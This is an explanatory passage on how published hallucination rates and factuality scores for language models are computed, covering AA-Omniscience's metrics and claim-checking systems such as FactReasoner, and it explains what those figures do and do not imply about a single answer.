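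1. It asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers that mean the same, such as "New York" and "NYC".
2. It starts with the most common answer and adds others in order of similarity. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. For each set of answers, a language model writes a claim that covers them, here "a coastal city".
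4. The researchers try the system on questions with known answers to find out how broad the claims must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

"A coastal city" is correct whether "largest" means by population (New York) or by area (Sitka, Alaska). The guarantee in step 4, like Neyman's for confidence intervals, applies to a long run of questions, not to any particular answer.

On a difficult set of factual questions, a model with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) made fewer factual errors than the much more capable GPT-4o by answering less specifically. Jiang and colleagues had changed the marking so that it did not penalise general answers, which made the small model's task easier. The result shows that a user who can accept "the 1890s" may get fewer falsehoods from a weak model than from a stronger one that always names a year, but it doesn't show that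 the small model had learned more facts. The broader claims were also not always accurate summaries. When one of the researchers checked 53 of them by hand and listed the answers each one covered, 81% of the listed answers were in the set the claim was meant to summarise, and the lists included 91% of the answers in those sets.

Ordinary tests discourage answers that are true but imprecise. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date, and a marker who wants the exact day gives the second no credit. When a country is about to move its capital, adding a date to the answer is more useful than naming a wider region. "Malabo, as of November 2025" names the city as precisely as "Malabo" does, and the decree in January did not make it false.

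## Published hallucination rates: what they say about a single answer

Few users keep a record of how often a model's answers were right, so most have to rely on published tests. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in an article titled *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59%, and on the rest it mostly admitted that it didn't know. The rate is therefore not the percentage of all its answers that were false, or the probability that its next answer will be false.

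### The test

The figure comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from reference works and official documents, then rewrote or dropped those that were ambiguous. Each has a short, exact answer that ideally only an expert would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the listed answer is 24.8.

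The models answer without web search or other tools. Their instructions tell them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A second language model then compares each reply with the key and gives it one of four grades. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with these four grades, the firm calculates:

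accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, but it does so only roughly. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer, while a common mistake learned from the training texts counts as a hallucination, even if the model would repeat it every time.

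### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and no reply is partially correct:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Declined | 20 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 20/40 = 50% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Wrong among answers given | 20/80 = 25% | 6/46 = 13% |
| Net score | 40 | 34 |

A researcher who will check every answer and wants as many correct ones as possible should choose A, which has the higher accuracy. A law firm might send a question to a human expert whenever the model declines it. The firm can use the hallucination rate to judge how well this works. Of the questions that the model cannot get right, half reach the expert with A and 90% with B.

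Someone who is reading an answer needs the third percentage. With no other information, the answer has a 25% probability of being wrong if it came from A, and 13% if it came from B. The hallucination rate would be the right figure only for a reader who already knew that the model had failed to find the correct answer. Using it here would repeat the mistake that Rabin warned against with his primality test, because it ignores how common correct answers are. If *h* is the hallucination rate and *A* the accuracy, and there are no partial answers,

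share of given answers that are wrong = *h*(1 − *A*) / (*A* + *h*(1 − *A*))

A third model gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. It has the same 50% hallucination rate as A, but only about 5% of the answers it gives are wrong.

The net score suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and for that user A is slightly better. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, A scores 60 − 60 = 0 and B scores 40 − 18 = 22. The two score the same when a wrong answer does about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

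### The figures for late 2026

At the beginning of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm had given 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. Combining the rates with the net scores gives the other columns, with "about" wherever a figure is calculated from rounded ones:

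| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | 4% | at least about 4% |

Argon's accuracy was no higher than 49%. With its 4% hallucination rate, a higher accuracy would have put it among the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 46, and it was not among them. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list, but it gave a wrong answer to more than two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. A reader should still expect one of its answers to be correct about three times in four.

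GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate must also be combined with its accuracy. Of the answers it gave, 28% would be wrong if its accuracy were 60%, and 20% if its accuracy were 70%.

These are large improvements. In the original test of November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 56% of the answers it gave were wrong. OpenAI's models improved mostly by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The later 59% does not show that the next version was worse, because the firm replaced many of the questions in October and says that scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

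A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A program that always printed "I don't know" would get 0%. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Applying a rate to one answer

The 7% applies to an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon only if the question resembles those in the test. Most everyday questions don't, because the firm deliberately chose difficult ones and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. For a question about the capital of Australia, 7% is probably far too high. It may be too low for a question about a village in Mongolia, since all the test questions are in English and many of the sources are British or American. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of reliable and unreliable models would hold for other sets of questions. Even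 within the test, the best model depended on the subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

The model must also be working under similar conditions. A chatbot that can search the web may have a quite different error rate from a model that answers from memory. Many models also have settings for how much effort they put into an answer. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it noted that its published scores were "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune (2026). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the model's technical documentation didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. A user who doesn't know which setting produced a score can't tell whether it applies to their own.

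Finally, the user must have no further evidence about the answer. Suppose you ask model A the same question again, and it would repeat 57 of its 60 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. If it repeats the answer you were given, the probability that the answer is wrong drops from 25% to 8/65, or about 12%. If it gives a different one, the probability that the first answer was wrong rises to 12/15, or 80%. The 25% was correct for a user who had asked only once, so this is the reference class problem again. Looking up the answer in a good encyclopedia would usually make both figures irrelevant.

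### When the answer key is wrong

Testers can count a model's errors only by comparing its answers with a key, which may also contain errors. For the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that "were ambiguous or had errors", according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models scored lower on the new version. The firm attributes this to the removal of the easy questions, so the drop doesn't show how much the faulty ones had affected earlier scores.

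People can dispute the grading even when the answer key is right. The instructions Jackson and colleagues gave the grading model in 2025 require a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the key. Yet in one of their examples, "1.75" is accepted as a man's height in metres when the key is 1.73. In two other examples, "100.2 million" is correct for a key of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a key of 28 million. For a question about which version of a program introduced a feature, "1.5" is incorrect if the key is 1.5.0, although the explanation describes that reply as "correct but incomplete".

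The last distinction affects the hallucination rate, because only incorrect replies count towards it. If the grader marked 5 of model A's 20 wrong answers partially correct instead, the model's rate would fall from 50% to 37.5%, while its accuracy would stay at 60%.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the grading model for AA-Omniscience and two other tests, which gives some evidence of how much grading affects scores. It reported that most models' scores on its overall index, which combines many tests, changed by less than a point, and that the largest change was a rise of 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It updated another test at the same time, so the new graders may not account for all of these changes. Scores on a single test may also have changed by more than the overall index did.

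Mistakes in the answer key distort results most for models that give few wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's figures correspond to about 586 right answers and 46 wrong ones. If 20 of those 46 were true but marked wrong by mistake, the share of its answers that were really wrong would fall from 7% to 4%, and its hallucination rate would fall from 11% to under 7%. For Claude Opus 5.5, with about 173 wrong answers, the same 20 mistakes would lower the share only from 21% to 19%. Errors in the key can also raise a model's score, because the test marks a false answer as correct if the model learned it from the same mistaken source that the question writer used.

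### Long answers

The answer to an AA-Omniscience question is a name, a date or a number, but people often ask for a biography or an explanation, which may contain dozens of claims. Researchers give such an answer a single score. "87% factual" usually means that a checking system split the answer into separate claims and found support for 87% of them, for example 26 out of 30.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Suppose an answer about Marie Curie says, "She was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910."

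1. A language model splits this into short claims, such as "She was born in Warsaw".
2. It replaces words like "she" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. The system searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim.
4. It decides whether the passages support the claim.

The year is wrong, because Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. If the system extracts three claims (Warsaw, 1867, and the chemistry prize in 1910), the answer is 67% factual. If it splits the last claim into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won it in 1910", the same answer is 75% factual. No single way of dividing an answer is correct, so scores are comparable only if the same system divided the answers.

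A claim is "supported" if at least one passage clearly backs it up, which depends on the sources the system searches. Marinescu and colleagues had a model answer 200 questions from a history forum, then checked the answers twice with the same version of their own system. It found support for 45% of the claims using Wikipedia and 76% using Google search results. Both checks covered the same answers, so the gap can't come from how many claims were true. Anyone who reads "unsupported" as "false" in the Wikipedia check is making a closed-world assumption, namely that Wikipedia supports every true claim.

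Accuracy alone is also not enough for these scores, because an answer with one safe claim can be 100% factual. One remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected in a good answer, capped at 1. If 22 claims are expected, an answer with 11 claims, all of them supported, has 100% accuracy but 50% recall. The usual way of combining the two figures, which gives more weight to the lower one, results in a score of 67%.

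A checker can estimate the overall share of supported claims accurately and still misjudge many individual claims. In 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, human judges found about 62% of the claims supported. FactScore, an older checker, gave an average of 59%, but it accepted many unsupported claims and rejected many supported ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out. FactReasoner's average was only slightly closer, at 60%, but its verdicts on individual claims agreed with the judges' more often.

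### A probability for each claim

*FactCorrector* (2026) explains that checkers such as FactScore ask a language model whether source passages support a claim. FactReasoner instead calculates a probability for the claim, which lets it deal with sources that disagree. It starts by giving the claim a 50% probability of being true and each passage a 99% probability. A language model then judges whether each passage implies the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it, and how strongly.

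In the paper's example, one passage implies a claim with strength 0.8, and another contradicts it with strength 0.9. If both passages were certainly reliable, the weight for the claim would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight against it would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the claim's probability would be 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Allowing for the 1% probability that each passage is false raises it to 32%. The system then finds a third passage, which doesn't address the claim but contradicts the second passage. This reduces the second passage's weight and raises the claim's probability to 59%.

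The claim was true or false all along, and only the evidence changed. Whether 59% is a good estimate depends on the starting values and on how well the language model judges the passages. Marinescu and colleagues compared the system's verdicts on the biographies with those of the human judges. This doesn't show that 59% of the claims the system rates at 59% are true, because a system can give good verdicts without being calibrated.

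FactReasoner scores a whole answer by counting every claim with a probability above 50% as supported. An answer with ten claims at 59% therefore gets the same perfect score as one with ten claims at 99%. If the probabilities are right, about six claims in the first answer are true and nearly all ten in the second. Averaging the probabilities would preserve this difference.

Marinescu and colleagues propose another summary, the average of −*P* log *P* over the claims, where *P* is a claim's probability. They say it is 0 when every claim is certainly true and infinite when every claim is certainly false. The second part is wrong, because −*P* log *P* also approaches 0 as *P* approaches 0. An answer whose claims are all certainly false would therefore get the same ideal score as one whose claims are all certainly true.

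### Three meanings of 0.87

The same number can be a share, a probability or a degree of truth:

| | What 0.87 would mean | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | A checker found support for 87% of the claims in an answer | Dividing the answer differently, or searching other sources |
| Probability | The evidence makes one particular claim 87% likely | New evidence about that claim |
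| Degree of truth | A vague claim, such as "Tom was bald", is mostly true | Tom gaining or losing hair |

The share of true claims in an answer is a poor guide to whether the whole answer is true. If 26 of its 30 claims are true and 4 are false, the answer is certainly false when taken as one long statement. A reader who picks one of the 30 at random has an 87% probability of picking a true one, but readers usually care about a particular date or dose, and models get some kinds of detail wrong more often than others. Separate probabilities for each claim are more useful because readers can use them to decide which claims to check first.

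FactReasoner assumes that every claim is either true or false. That is reasonable for Curie's place of birth, but a biography may also say that a man was bald, or influential. The system returns 0.5 when it finds nothing relevant, and it might also return 0.5 for a borderline claim after finding several passages that describe the man's hair in detail. More searching could help in the first case, but in the second a reader would learn more from the number of hairs than from the 0.5.
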